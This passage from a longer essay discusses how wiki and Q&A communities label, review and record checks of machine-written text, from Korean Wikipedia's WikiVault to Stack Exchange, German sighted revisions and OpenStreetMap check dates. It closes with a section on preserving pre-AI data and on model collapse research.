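However, contributors can technically bypass the tag, and it doesn't cover text pasted in from another chatbot, so some of the comparison articles may also contain machine-written text. The study also doesn't estimate hidden AI use before or after WikiVault arrived, which is the most important figure for the argument for labels. Some editors probably did switch from unlabelled chatbots to WikiVault, since Korean editors had already tried chatbots for translation and found that they handled the markup badly. This gave them a practical reason to use the labelled tool. If a labelled tool worked no better than an ordinary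 chatbot, it would have to rely on editors' goodwill to disclose their AI use.

### How reviewing fell behind

Song and colleagues interviewed editors who reviewed their translations in very different ways. One newcomer compared the English article, WikiVault's version and Google Translate's before deciding what to change. A veteran of more than ten years usually published the output at once and added it to a personal list to review later. Another saw little need for extensive review, because the tool's translations were hard to tell from their own.

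The Korean Wikipedia already had a category for unreviewed translations, and editors used to hold events to repair the worst of them. WikiVault increased the number of these translations without adding reviewers. One administrator told the researchers that "3,366 articles remain" in the category. Editors set up a separate list for unreviewed WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through it, but the backlog persisted.

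One interviewee began to fear a proposal to ban AI altogether, and suggested limiting how many translations each person could make per day. They also wanted administrators to be able to withdraw the tool from people who abused it. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit for each user on 23 February 2026. The study's data end that day, so they don't show whether the limit reduced the backlog.

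Supporters of a ban can say they predicted this outcome. Volunteers could not check machine text as fast as others published it, even though most of the people publishing it were experienced and every edit had a label. Supporters of labels can answer that the Korean editors saw the problem while it was growing, knew which tool had caused it and could slow that tool down. A site where people paste in text from dozens of chatbots has no equivalent control.

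A label alone does not limit volume. Lebleu, who proposed the English Wikipedia's ban, was worried about how much AI agents could produce. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu said in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The Korean limit works because WikiVault runs on a central service that can count each person's requests.

### What came across from the English Wikipedia

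WikiVault makes translating from English much easier than writing from other sources, and the translations kept the English edition's editorial choices. A Korean administrator said that English articles may call an athlete "one of the world's best" if a source supports it, but that the Korean edition's neutrality rule doesn't allow such praise even with a source. The administrator also had to correct Central Asian names that English articles spelled in a form derived from Russian. Other editors added background that the English writers had assumed their readers would know.

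Some editors began to treat the English versions of articles and information boxes as the correct ones. They also adopted the sources cited in English, often without seeing them. One interviewee checked references that were freely available online, but said that many others were in libraries and hard to access from Korea, so "you have to trust it". A Korean footnote may therefore cite a book that the editor has never opened. Readers can't tell this from the `wikivault` tag, which shows which tool was used but not how much the editor checked.

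The Korean Wikipedia community worried that its edition would become a copy of the English one, and organised an event for writing about local subjects. One editor travelled to the towns of Gongju and Buyeo to collect photographs and material. Song and colleagues found no overall fall in the amount of text added to articles without an English counterpart, but only 55 people used the tool, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if thousands did.

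### Hidden answers and mixed answers on Stack Exchange

On the Korean Wikipedia, machine translations appear before review. Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, tried the reverse order in a trial described in Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* (2025). A language model answered questions that met criteria set for the site, such as the question's age. At first, only moderators and users with enough reputation (points earned for useful contributions) could see an answer, edit it and vote on it. If enough of them verified the answer and its score was positive, it became public under the name "Answer Bot".

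This design puts the label where the author's name normally appears, so readers will see it. The label is rather crude, since "Answer Bot" remains the credited author even if a reviewer has rewritten half the answer. When reviewers are short of time, unreviewed answers stay hidden instead of accumulating in public.

According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, reviewers needed at least 50 points, and the trial ran on the sites for arts and crafts, Raspberry Pi computers and user experience. Stack Overflow did not take part. The reaction on the network's discussion site was largely negative.

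The moderators of another site, on web applications, had seen an early version. One concluded that the answers were long, repetitive and mediocre, and took substantial effort to check and edit even on familiar subjects. In February 2025 a company employee thought the experiment would very likely end without becoming a permanent feature. A later version of Stack Overflow's page *Answer Assistant* describes the experiment in the past tense and gives no results. The trial seems to have failed more because of the answers and the reviewing than because of the label, which nobody had much chance to test.

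The company then put a language model on Stack Overflow in another form, a chatbot called AI Assist that answers visitors directly. AI Assist had started as a separate site in June 2025. According to Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025), the system first searches the network for relevant posts and shows the best ones with credit to their authors. A language model then examines these posts and adds to them where they seem incomplete, so a single reply can contain both volunteers' words and the model's. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model answers alone.

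Users objected to this mixture when Stack Overflow (2025) announced that AI Assist was moving onto its main site in December. One had asked how to attach a function to a single object in Python. AI Assist produced code identical to an accepted answer from 14 years earlier, but didn't link to it. When the user asked for a reference, it gave an unrelated post. A staff member explained that the first search had found nothing relevant, and that the company credits only posts the search retrieves. The model may well have learned the solution from that answer during training, but it keeps no record of where it learned anything.

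A volunteer's answer can thus reach a reader as a quotation with a name, or as the model's own text without one. Labelling the unnamed text as machine-made is accurate because a model did produce the words, but it conceals the human source. Users were particularly annoyed because the company had called attribution "non-negotiable". In February 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *AI Assist Changelog*, the company moved the source boxes to the bottom of each reply in a redesigned test version of the site "to prioritize the answer".

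### Two labelling proposals that failed

The English Wikipedia considered a disclosure rule before it turned to a ban. The proposal would have required editors to check a language model's output by hand and disclose its use, "including which model". Other editors could have removed text without further discussion if it broke the rule.

Naming the model would have helped editors find its mistakes. If one model turned out to misdate treaties, for example, they could have listed its contributions and checked them first, as they can with a faulty bot's. Even the Korean tag identifies only WikiVault, not the model behind it.

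The proposal failed because it did not reach consensus within a reasonable time, the only reason given in the notice on its page. The text combined a duty to check, a duty to disclose and a penalty, and was to apply "regardless of other policies and guidelines", so anyone who disliked one part had grounds to oppose the whole. Nobody could have verified which model an editor had used. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* points out that narrower rules did better. One of them limits the use of language models in formal debates on discussion pages.

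Wikimedia contributors also turned down a separate site for AI-generated media. The site's web address would have labelled every file for as long as it stayed there. But the site would largely have duplicated Wikimedia Commons, the library of images and recordings that Wikipedia draws on. Commons' *AI-generated media* page allows AI images that are realistically useful for education and lets users nominate the others for deletion. A second site would therefore mostly have attracted files that Commons did not want.

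Commons editors made that page a guideline in June 2024 with a "clear numerical consensus", according to Wikimedia Commons' *Village pump/Proposals/Archive/2024/06* (2024). Pictures are easier to label than text because each file has its own description page, which a paragraph in an encyclopedia lacks. The uploader has to state the file's copyright status there. In the United States and most other countries, a work without a human author has no copyright, so an honest uploader has to mention the machine anyway.

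### What happens to a tagged paragraph

Suppose an editor uses WikiVault to add four sentences about a lighthouse's lamp to an existing Korean article. The page history contains a tagged version, and comparing it with the previous version shows which sentences are new. The tag may cover too much, since the editor could have rewritten two of the sentences before publishing. A reader of the article sees an ordinary paragraph. So does a developer who downloads only the current text, because Wikimedia distributes the tags in a separate file. A developer who downloads the full history and the tags can still identify all four sentences.

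A second editor then rewords the paragraph in the normal editing window, and the new version has no `wikivault` tag. Anyone can still find the tagged version in the page history. But a program that credits each word to the person who first added it will credit most of the paragraph to the second editor, although the facts, their order and the footnotes came from the machine translation. A developer who removes only the words that first appeared in tagged versions will keep most of the paragraph as human writing.

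A third editor splits the paragraph and moves its last two sentences to a section on shipwrecks. Readers see two ordinary paragraphs, while the history shows text removed from one place and added in another. Some programs detect the move, but others treat the two sentences as new and credit them to the third editor, who didn't write them.

Finally, a fourth editor copies the shipwreck sentences into the article on the nearby port. That article's history shows only an untagged edit from a human account. Wikipedia's licence requires people who copy text to credit the original article, which they usually do with a link in the edit summary. A reader can follow that link to the lighthouse article and work back through its history to the tag, but if the fourth editor leaves the summary blank, the port article's history doesn't show where the sentences came from.

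A cautious developer might discard every article that has ever had a tagged edit. This would remove the lighthouse article, including everything people wrote in it, but keep the port article with its machine-translated sentences.

Better search tools could fix some of this. A research task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's developers plan their work, proposes an index of changes across articles that would show who added a particular term or source. If both articles cited the same obscure history of the harbour, the index could connect them even after someone had reworded every sentence, but not if an editor had also replaced the footnote.

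### Labels on single statements

Wikidata, another Wikimedia project, avoids part of the problem by storing facts separately instead of in paragraphs. Each statement has a subject, a property and a value, such as a town, its population and a number. Contributors can attach references to each statement, so the label belongs to the fact and edits elsewhere on the page do not affect it. Developers who download the statements also get the references.

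Some of these references record a method instead of a publication. A program that copies a birth date from the French Wikipedia can mark it as imported from there. A contributor who deduces a value, such as a person's sex from their first name, can mark the statement as inferred and say how. Later users can see from these marks that the value may be right but that nobody has cited an independent source for it. They can then keep the statement, look for a better source or filter out all statements with the same mark.

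Encyclopedia prose is harder to divide up, because one sentence may contain four facts and a judgement about how they fit together. Editors would hardly tolerate filling in a form for each. Wikidata's references can also go out of date, because the software lets someone change a population figure without updating the reference.

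## The case for recording who checked a claim instead of who wrote it

Labels such as `wikivault` don't show whether anyone checked the text. People who hold the third view want projects to record who checked it, when, and against what. They care much less about who or what wrote it.

Knowing that a person wrote a claim is a poor substitute for knowing that someone checked it. People misread sources, guess and make typing errors, even when they are paid to be accurate. In 2005 the journal *Nature* compared 42 Wikipedia articles with their Britannica counterparts and found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica (cited in Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025, *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?*). Machine-written text is sometimes right, and Wiki Education allows flagged text back if the contributor can support it.

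Authorship is still useful when nobody has checked a claim, because it suggests where to look first. Wiki Education's staff found unsupported citations by starting with text that a detector had flagged as machine-written. But human-written text can go unchecked for a very long time, even in articles that Wikipedia's editors consider their best.

### Errors in featured articles

Editors have rated about 0.1 per cent of the English Wikipedia's articles "featured" after reviewing them for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style. One featured article appears on the main page each day. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) described using a language model to look for mistakes in featured articles. Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits since 2003, published the piece in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers.

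For a month from early October 2025, Bayer gave ChatGPT 5 "Extended Thinking" a link to each day's featured article and asked it to find at least one error. He investigated each alleged error himself, often after reading up on the subject. When he agreed, he usually corrected the article in his own words.

ChatGPT reported 56 errors in 31 articles. Bayer confirmed 38 (68 per cent) and corrected 35. He rejected 13, could not settle four and judged one not applicable. Twenty-eight of the articles had at least one confirmed error, which gives the 90 per cent in his title. He found a few errors nitpicky but considered the vast majority important to correct.

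Some of the errors had been there for years, since before ChatGPT was released. The information box for 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave it 70 floors instead of 67 because of apparent vandalism in 2020. The article on the Gunpowder Plot had called the Sheriff of Worcestershire the Sheriff of Worcester for almost 16 years. The end date given for an American politician's term of office had been wrong for almost 13 years, since an edit whose summary mentioned only formatting.

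Another error was only a week old. An article on a snooker tournament had said that the winner needed "foul shots" in the penultimate frame of the final. A copyeditor changed this to "four snookers", apparently after misreading "foul" as "four". A quality review doesn't protect an article against later edits, so a record of a check has to identify the version the reviewer read.

Bayer decided what counted as an error, and another editor, Wehwalt, disputed one of these decisions. The article on the British fourpenny coin said that the coin and a threepenny coin of the same diameter "could not co-exist", although both circulated for about ten years. Bayer counted this as an error and rewrote the sentence. Wehwalt replied that the original was a normal way of saying that the arrangement could not last, and that Bayer's "may have been a reason" added a doubt that was not in the source. Without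 this error, the count would be 27 of 31 articles, or 87 per cent.

Several editors also objected to the headline because Bayer had tested only 31 of roughly 6,800 featured articles. The 31 were not a random sample either, since main-page selection favours variety and recently promoted articles. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of articles containing an error would run from about 75 to 97 per cent. The lower figure would still be enough to show that careful human authorship does not amount to verification.

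Comparing articles with one another reveals another kind of error. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (2025), Bayer's summary of a conference paper, estimates that at least 3.3 per cent of facts in the English edition are inconsistent. The researchers used CLAIRE, a system in which a language model helps people find contradictions.

### What a German reviewer attests

The German Wikipedia has recorded one kind of check since May 2008. Once an experienced editor marks a version of an article as "sighted", or reviewed, logged-out readers see that version by default, while logged-in users see the latest one, reviewed or not. According to The Signpost's *Sighted revisions introduced on the German Wikipedia* (2008), many supporters wanted an alternative to locking prominent pages, so that newcomers could still edit them without exposing every reader to vandalism.

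In 2019, the German Wikipedia defined a reviewed version as one that a regular author had looked through and found free of obvious vandalism, as quoted in *Wikipedia*, a Saarland University teaching handout. The definition explicitly does not cover whether the content is correct. A reviewer can therefore properly approve a well-written paragraph without opening any of its sources.

Editors can automatically receive the right to review other people's changes after 60 days and 300 edits, if they meet some further conditions. About 18,700 accounts had this right in 2019. Another 37,000 had a more limited status, available after 30 days and 150 edits, which lets editors' own changes go live without anyone else's approval. An editor with this status could paste in a chatbot's paragraph and readers would see it at once.

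In July 2025 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, a German Sunday newspaper, examined more than 1,000 random articles from German Wikipedia. Its reporters used AI to look for anomalies, which the paper's archive staff then investigated. According to heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*, an article counted as defective only if two human reviewers were convinced that something in it was wrong.

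More than a third of the articles had problems. At least 20 per cent contained outdated information, and almost as many contained information that was never correct. In *How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?*, a video report for the broadcaster DW, Nieberg (2026) puts the total at 40 per cent. People checked only what the AI had flagged, so the test could have missed other errors.

It also produced some false alarms. The newspaper had faulted the article on the A99, in Scotland, for saying that the road continues beyond its junction with the A836. The road does continue, to a ferry landing, and the newspaper later admitted its mistake. Under the newspaper's own rule, two people should have confirmed the supposed error before it went on the list.

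The German reviews could not have prevented the outdated entries even if every reviewer had opened every source. The article on Levi Strauss, the jeans company, gave a shop count from 2009. A reviewer could have checked that figure in 2009 and found it correct, and it would still have been badly wrong by 2025.

### Check dates on the map

Maps go out of date even faster, since a café may close the week after someone maps it. OpenStreetMap records when an object last changed, but this is a poor guide to when anyone last looked at it. A mapper may split a road in two to add a bus route without knowing anything about the road's surface. Another may visit the road, find every detail correct and so change nothing.

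OpenStreetMap mappers can label an object with the date it was checked. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:survey:date*, `survey:date` gives the date someone last surveyed the object or verified it in person. The more general `check_date` does not specify an in-person visit. Mappers can also date a check of a single property, as in `check_date:smoothness` for a road's surface.

StreetComplete, an Android app, collects such checks from people who are out walking. It asks them simple questions about nearby objects and enters the answers in the map. For details that often change, such as opening hours, it asks again at intervals, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki. It asks again after four years how many bicycles fit in a parking area, according to the wiki's *StreetComplete/Quests* page. If the answer is the same, a new `check_date` records that somebody has confirmed it.

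Supporters of recording checks want something close to this. If a program imported a bicycle stand's record from a city's database in 2015 and a passer-by counted the spaces last month, the map can show the recent count, and the import no longer matters much.

But a date alone doesn't show how the person checked. When the developer of another mapping app announced that it would use `check_date`, Marc_marc (2022), in *Every Door editor*, objected on OpenStreetMap's mailing list that the label was ambiguous. Some mappers used it for the day they looked at a business's website, which may stay up for years after the business closes. Mappers were still debating the label in 2026, when the newsletter weeklyOSM reported a forum discussion on whether StreetComplete should use it more widely. They discussed how reliable the dates were and how close a user's phone had to be to the object.

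Mappers also need to know what a date covers. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:check date:poi* describes a label for a whole stretch of street. The label records the day someone checked that every object of one kind, such as every bench, was on the map. It does not confirm that each bench's details are right. The label can also confirm that a street has no benches. Without it, a street without benches would look the same on the map as one nobody had surveyed.

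### A full record of one check

A full record would include the exact claim, the relevant passage in the source, the checker, the date and the method. It would also state the result, since some checks fail and others are inconclusive. One of Bayer's unresolved cases shows why each part is useful.

Wikipedia's featured article for 24 October 2025 was about the red-billed quelea, a small African bird. It said the bird had been "introduced to Réunion in 2000". About ten years earlier, someone without an account had added, without a source, that this happened "in 2000-s". Another editor took that for a typo and changed it to "in 2000". Much later, a third editor added a footnote for the whole section, possibly without checking every statement in it. The article now had a precise year and a footnote, although perhaps nobody had ever seen that year in a source.

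ChatGPT proposed 2002 instead. Bayer found French sources that mentioned a colony on the island in 2001, so 2002 was too late, but he could not rule out that the first birds had arrived in 2000. If Wikipedia stored full records, the one for this claim might look as follows.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The red-billed quelea was "introduced to Réunion in 2000" |
| Source passage | A French page on the island's wildlife puts the first report at the very start of the 2000s and the first colony in 2001 |
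| Checker | Tilman Bayer |
| Date | About 24 October 2025 |
| Method | ChatGPT questioned the year; Bayer read the sources he could find online |
| Result | Unresolved |

An editor with a good handbook of the island's birds could continue from here without repeating Bayer's search. If someone later changed the year, the software could detect that the sentence no longer matched the stored claim and mark the check as out of date. A record made ten years ago would have let the software flag the change from "2000-s" to "2000" in the same way. It is harder to tell whether a check still holds when an editor or a language model rewords the sentence but keeps the year. A strict rule would cancel the check after any change, which is safe but wastes a lot of earlier work.

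The table does not list the sentence's author. Knowing that a person typed the sentence would do little to help someone decide whether to rely on the year.

Even a good record can preserve a mistake if the source is wrong. The Wikipedia article on the actor Chris Pratt said *People* magazine had ranked him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. The HuffPost article in the footnote supports this, but Bayer thought *People* had probably never published a numbered ranking. Someone who checked the sentence against its footnote would correctly record a match. Wikipedia's verifiability rule has this limit in general, but storing the source passage at least lets a later reader see what the check relied on.

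### Whether a machine may do the checking

Checking by hand is slow. To do the job instead, a program has to pick out a claim, retrieve the source in the footnote, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Bayer gave ChatGPT a broader task, since it could search the web for any kind of error, but his notes on the 13 reports he rejected show how several of these steps can fail.

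In at least four of the 13, ChatGPT seems to have misread the Wikipedia page. For example, it reported that the inflation-adjusted cost of 70 Pine Street was blank when the page displayed the figure correctly. In four others, the source cited in the article did support the disputed statement. ChatGPT rejected a footnote for the sales of the video game *Terraria* because the cited article was about another game, but that article also gave the *Terraria* figure. For the dates of an ancient siege, it relied on the Greek historian Polybius, whose work is free online, while the Wikipedia article had taken its dates from a modern book that ChatGPT probably could not open.

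An editor who accepted all 56 reports without checking them would have made roughly one unjustified change for every two justified ones. That is a poor record for a program that edits alone, but the reports are still useful for showing a knowledgeable person where to look. Bayer's figures come from a model that is more than a year old, and a current one would probably do better.

However, these figures cover only the errors that ChatGPT reported. Someone who wants to store machine checks also needs to know how often the program approves a claim that its source does not support. Bayer's experiment cannot provide this figure because his prompt demanded at least one error, so ChatGPT never had to declare an article correct. He also did not look systematically for errors it had missed.

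Hog Farm, an editor who writes about American history, saw promise in using the model to compare parts of the same article, but did not trust it for claims that required reading a book. ChatGPT had correctly flagged that the politician's dates in the information box disagreed with the text. It then wrongly claimed that he served in only one session of the Confederate Congress, apparently after misreading a list in another Wikipedia article. Hog Farm cited a printed book that contradicted this. Other editors pointed out that many websites copy from Wikipedia, so a program that searches the web may find a Wikipedia error repeated on another site and treat it as confirmation.

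Finding internal contradictions is a good task for a machine because a person can confirm them in seconds. Andrew, another editor, ran Google's Gemini on an article about the German battleship *Pommern*. Gemini found that the information box listed 20 light guns and the text listed 22. The main author had changed one number in 2022 and forgotten to change the other. Andrew did not know which number was right, so someone still had to consult a source.

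If a project stores machine checks, it should label them as machine checks. A reader could then see which model compared a claim with which passage, and when, and that no person had verified the claim. A later editor could repeat the comparison.

### When a model both writes and checks

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, leaves most of this work to its language model, Grok. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the English Wikipedia. Shortly after its launch, Grokipedia had just under 900,000 pages, nearly all of which shared a title with a Wikipedia article.

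Some pages were plain copies, which the researchers identified by a notice at the bottom saying that the content comes from Wikipedia. They counted the other pages as rewritten. They then used each article's readership, number of references and recent edits to model which articles Grokipedia included and which of those it rewrote. Other things being equal, an article in the lowest readership group had a 0.5 per cent chance of inclusion, compared with 83 per cent for one in the highest group.

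Among the included articles, the most popular were more likely to remain unchanged. Articles with many references were more likely to be rewritten, as were those that Wikipedia's editors had recently argued over. The number of references was the strongest predictor of rewriting. This makes checks harder to preserve, because articles with many footnotes offer the most opportunities to compare a claim with its source. Any comparison a Wikipedia editor had made would apply to the old wording, and someone would have to repeat it for Grok's.

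Hadad and colleagues found that the two encyclopedias gave largely the same account of who did what to whom, though Grokipedia used more language of praise or conflict on some topics. They did not test which encyclopedia was more accurate. Earlier studies they cite found that Grokipedia's articles were usually longer and relied more on non-academic or less reliable sources.

Registered users can propose corrections to Grokipedia, but a language model decides whether to accept them and explains its decision. If the model misread a source when writing a page, it may well repeat the error when reviewing a correction. According to PolitiFact (2025), a fact-checking site, readers could not see what edits had been made, and it was unclear whether a person or Grok corrected errors. Without an edit history, an outsider cannot tell what anyone checked or changed, even though the page may well be right.

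### Showing the state of an article elsewhere

Many people read Wikipedia's text on other sites or in a chatbot's answer, where they do not see the edit history. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has been working on an attribution framework to show these readers when someone last edited an article, how complete the article is and which warnings are still open.

This would help readers notice neglected articles, but none of the three signals records whether anyone has checked a claim. A recent edit can even make an article look more reliable than it is. A week before the snooker article reached the main page, it had a recent edit date because someone had just introduced the error about the four snookers.

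A warning on an article is informative, but the lack of one means little. About 8,000 pages on the German Wikipedia had a notice that they were out of date, while the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* estimated from its sample that more than 600,000 needed one. A chatbot that passed on every notice would still give no warning for nearly 99 per cent of the outdated articles.

If Wikipedia had better information, the framework could carry it. A reader might see next to a population figure that someone had compared the figure with the census in March, instead of that someone had edited the page on Tuesday.

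### What checks cost, and what a click is worth

The most serious objection to recording checks is that there are too few people to make them. The German Wikipedia has more than three million articles, about four times as many as in 2008, but only about half as many volunteers as it had then. If each article contained only ten claims worth checking and each check took five minutes, checking them all would take 2.5 million hours, or more than 400 hours for each of the edition's roughly 6,000 regular contributors. Many of the claims would need checking again a few years later.

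Checking only the popular articles would not solve the problem. The newspaper found that almost 90 per cent of page views went to the 99 per cent of articles that were not in the public eye at the time. Leonhard Dobusch, an organisation researcher who also edits Wikipedia, suggested paying about 50 editors to keep articles up to date, each responsible for some 60,000 articles, at a cost of around €5 million a year. A representative of Wikimedia Germany, the association that supports the project there, said paying editors for this work was not realistic.

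Supporters can reply that volunteers already make many checks and that the projects don't keep the results. An editor who reads a source before changing a sentence could store the relevant passage in perhaps another minute. People also work quickly when someone points them to a particular problem. Less than two weeks after the newspaper published its list of defective articles, German volunteers had dealt with about a quarter of the issues. This suggests that a project could start with claims that a person or program has questioned, and accept that most others will have no recorded check for years.

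A recorded check may also be no more than a click. A StreetComplete user can confirm a shop's opening hours without checking the sign on the door, and the app rewards contributions with achievements. A German Wikipedia reviewer with a long queue can approve a version after a glance. These records look the same as those of someone who took care.

Asking checkers to quote the source passage makes it harder to record a check they never did, though a hurried checker can still have a chatbot find a plausible quotation. The main benefit is that the next person can compare the passage with the claim in about a minute. If an editor has recorded a thousand checks, others could repeat fifty chosen at random. If ten of those turned out to be wrong, they would have good reason to distrust the other 950 and could list them all by account, as they do with a faulty bot's edits.

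## The case for preserving dated copies from before machine text spread

Unlike bans, labels and recorded checks, preserving old copies does not require volunteers to act on each new edit. A copy of Wikipedia from November 2022 contains almost no text from language models, and later edits to the live site cannot change it. Supporters of the fourth view want institutions to store such copies, date them and keep them open to everyone.

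John Graham-Cumming, a programmer and board member of the internet company Cloudflare, created a website in March 2023 for content from before AI writing was widespread. He described the site in a June 2025 blog post, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025). The post compares such content to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions. Kyle McDonald, a programmer and artist, had drawn a similar comparison on 5 December 2022, the day Stack Overflow announced its ban. Graham-Cumming does not object to AI text as such. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, he said the idea was to keep track of "stuff that we know humans made".

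### Old steel and old text

Nuclear explosions from 1945 onwards spread radioactive particles through the air, and steelmaking uses a great deal of air. The new steel was slightly radioactive, which interfered with sensitive radiation detectors, so laboratories looked for older metal, often from ships. Pant gives the example of the battleship USS *Indiana*, whose hull steel became part of a shielded room in Richland, Washington, where staff measure radioactivity inside people's bodies.

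An early date is more valuable on text than on steel in one respect, because a physicist can measure the radioactivity of a new steel plate, but nobody has an equally dependable way to test whether a person wrote a new paragraph. Otherwise, the comparison with old steel exaggerates the scarcity of both. Lab News' *Lab Babble* points out that science needs little old steel, that one battleship could supply many Geiger counters, and that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal anyway. People also still write without AI, so human text is not running out.

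Linguists who study how people write need human text whatever happens to AI. AI developers also want it, to train models. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues call data from before 2022 an "essential resource" for training. Their case rests largely on model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

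### How models trained on copies lose variety

Burden and colleagues illustrate model collapse with hats. If 1 per cent of people wear red hats and everyone else wears blue ones, a random sample of 20 people will contain no red hats about 82 per cent of the time. A model trained on that sample may write only about blue hats. Once its output joins the pool, red hats might make up 0.5 per cent of the mentions, and the next sample of 20 will contain none about 90 per cent of the time. After enough rounds, red hats are no longer mentioned, even though every remaining sentence about blue hats may be true.

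A simple numerical example shows how fast this can happen. Someone draws n numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose centre is the mean μ and whose variance σ² is the average squared distance from μ. They then fit a new normal distribution to those numbers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the numbers most probable. The fitted mean is m, the average of the numbers, and the fitted variance is s², their average squared distance from m.

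The fitted variance tends to be too small, because m sits in the middle of the sample and is therefore closer to the numbers than μ is. For any sample,

average of (x − μ)² = s² + (m − μ)².

Over many samples, the left side averages σ² and the last term averages σ²/n. That leaves an average of σ²(1 − 1/n) for s².

If we then draw n new numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat, each round multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/n). With n = 100, about 37 per cent is left after 100 rounds. A few unusually wide runs pull up that average, and a typical run ends with roughly 13 per cent. Larger samples slow the decline, so with n = 10,000 the same 100 rounds remove only about 1 per cent of the expected variance.

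Statisticians can correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance in an individual run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random gains and losses multiply from round to round, so a 10 per cent gain followed by a 10 per cent loss leaves 99 per cent of the starting value.

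"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data", published in *Nature*, did much to make model collapse widely known. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The researchers also tested OPT-125m, a language model that was small even then. They first trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation of each passage, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations.

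Shumailov and colleagues scored each generation on real Wikipedia text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of the original text. The researchers found only minor degradation when each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data.

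### What happens when the old data stays

The 10 per cent result already suggested that the decline depends on discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers don't usually do this, since new text is added to the old text on the web. They compared training on data that was replaced each round with training on data that accumulated.

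Now suppose that, in the bell-curve example, the new numbers are added to a pool of all the earlier ones, including the original sample, and each round fits a distribution to the whole pool. The same algebra gives an expected loss of 1/n of the variance in round one, 1/(4n) in round two, and 1/(nk²) in round k. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total expected loss stays below about 1.64/n however long the process continues.

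| Rounds (n = 100) | Expected variance left if new data replace old | Expected variance left if new data join old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old, but stays below a fixed ceiling if the data accumulate. Using a larger dataset that is entirely synthetic, meaning machine-made, slows the growth of error but does not limit it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the ceiling to a wider family of statistical models. In this setting, the developer trains on everything collected so far, without distinguishing real from synthetic data. Avoiding runaway error therefore requires neither labels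 nor a detector, provided that the original data remain in the training set.

The team also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a collection of very simple short stories. When each round's machine-made stories replaced the earlier data, error rose from round to round, and by the eighth round one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows a benefit from keeping the starting data but not any special benefit from human writing.

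Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. Error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. Reference works contain many small details like these, such as a village's disused railway halt or a fault that affects one version of a program. A model could lose them while its average error stayed low.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which also used simplified models, reached a much gloomier conclusion. Training on a mixture of real and synthetic data continues to give worse results than training on the same total amount of real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Larger models are generally harmed more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of this research, as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can halt improvement.

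These results are compatible because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* means a lasting gap between the mixture and purely real data. A model can stop improving and still be usable. *Position* (2025), a paper about these conflicting definitions, notes that under accumulation the share of real data falls towards zero while error stays bounded. Some earlier results had guaranteed stability if the real share stayed high enough, and people misread this sufficient condition as a necessary one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that larger samples cannot prevent collapse under pure replacement, and finds that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

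A good checker can also stop the decline. If each model repeats the errors in its training text and gets a tenth of the remaining facts wrong, about 65 per cent of the facts are wrong after ten rounds. If a checker removes nine in ten wrong statements and one in ten correct ones in each round, the share of wrong statements in the training text settles at about 1.4 per cent. The checker has to use evidence from outside that text, such as an independent source or direct observation, because a checker that had learned from the same text would pass many of the errors. Even a perfect checker only removes false statements and can't restore facts that have dropped out of the text.

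In the early 2000s, Graham-Cumming's email filter POPFile could treat its own decisions as correct and train on them. This worked better than he expected, because the filter learned only from messages it had classified with fairly high confidence, and spam differed so clearly from ordinary mail that those classifications were usually right. In an encyclopedia, it is harder to separate true sentences from false ones that sound plausible.

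### Which assumptions fit Wikipedia

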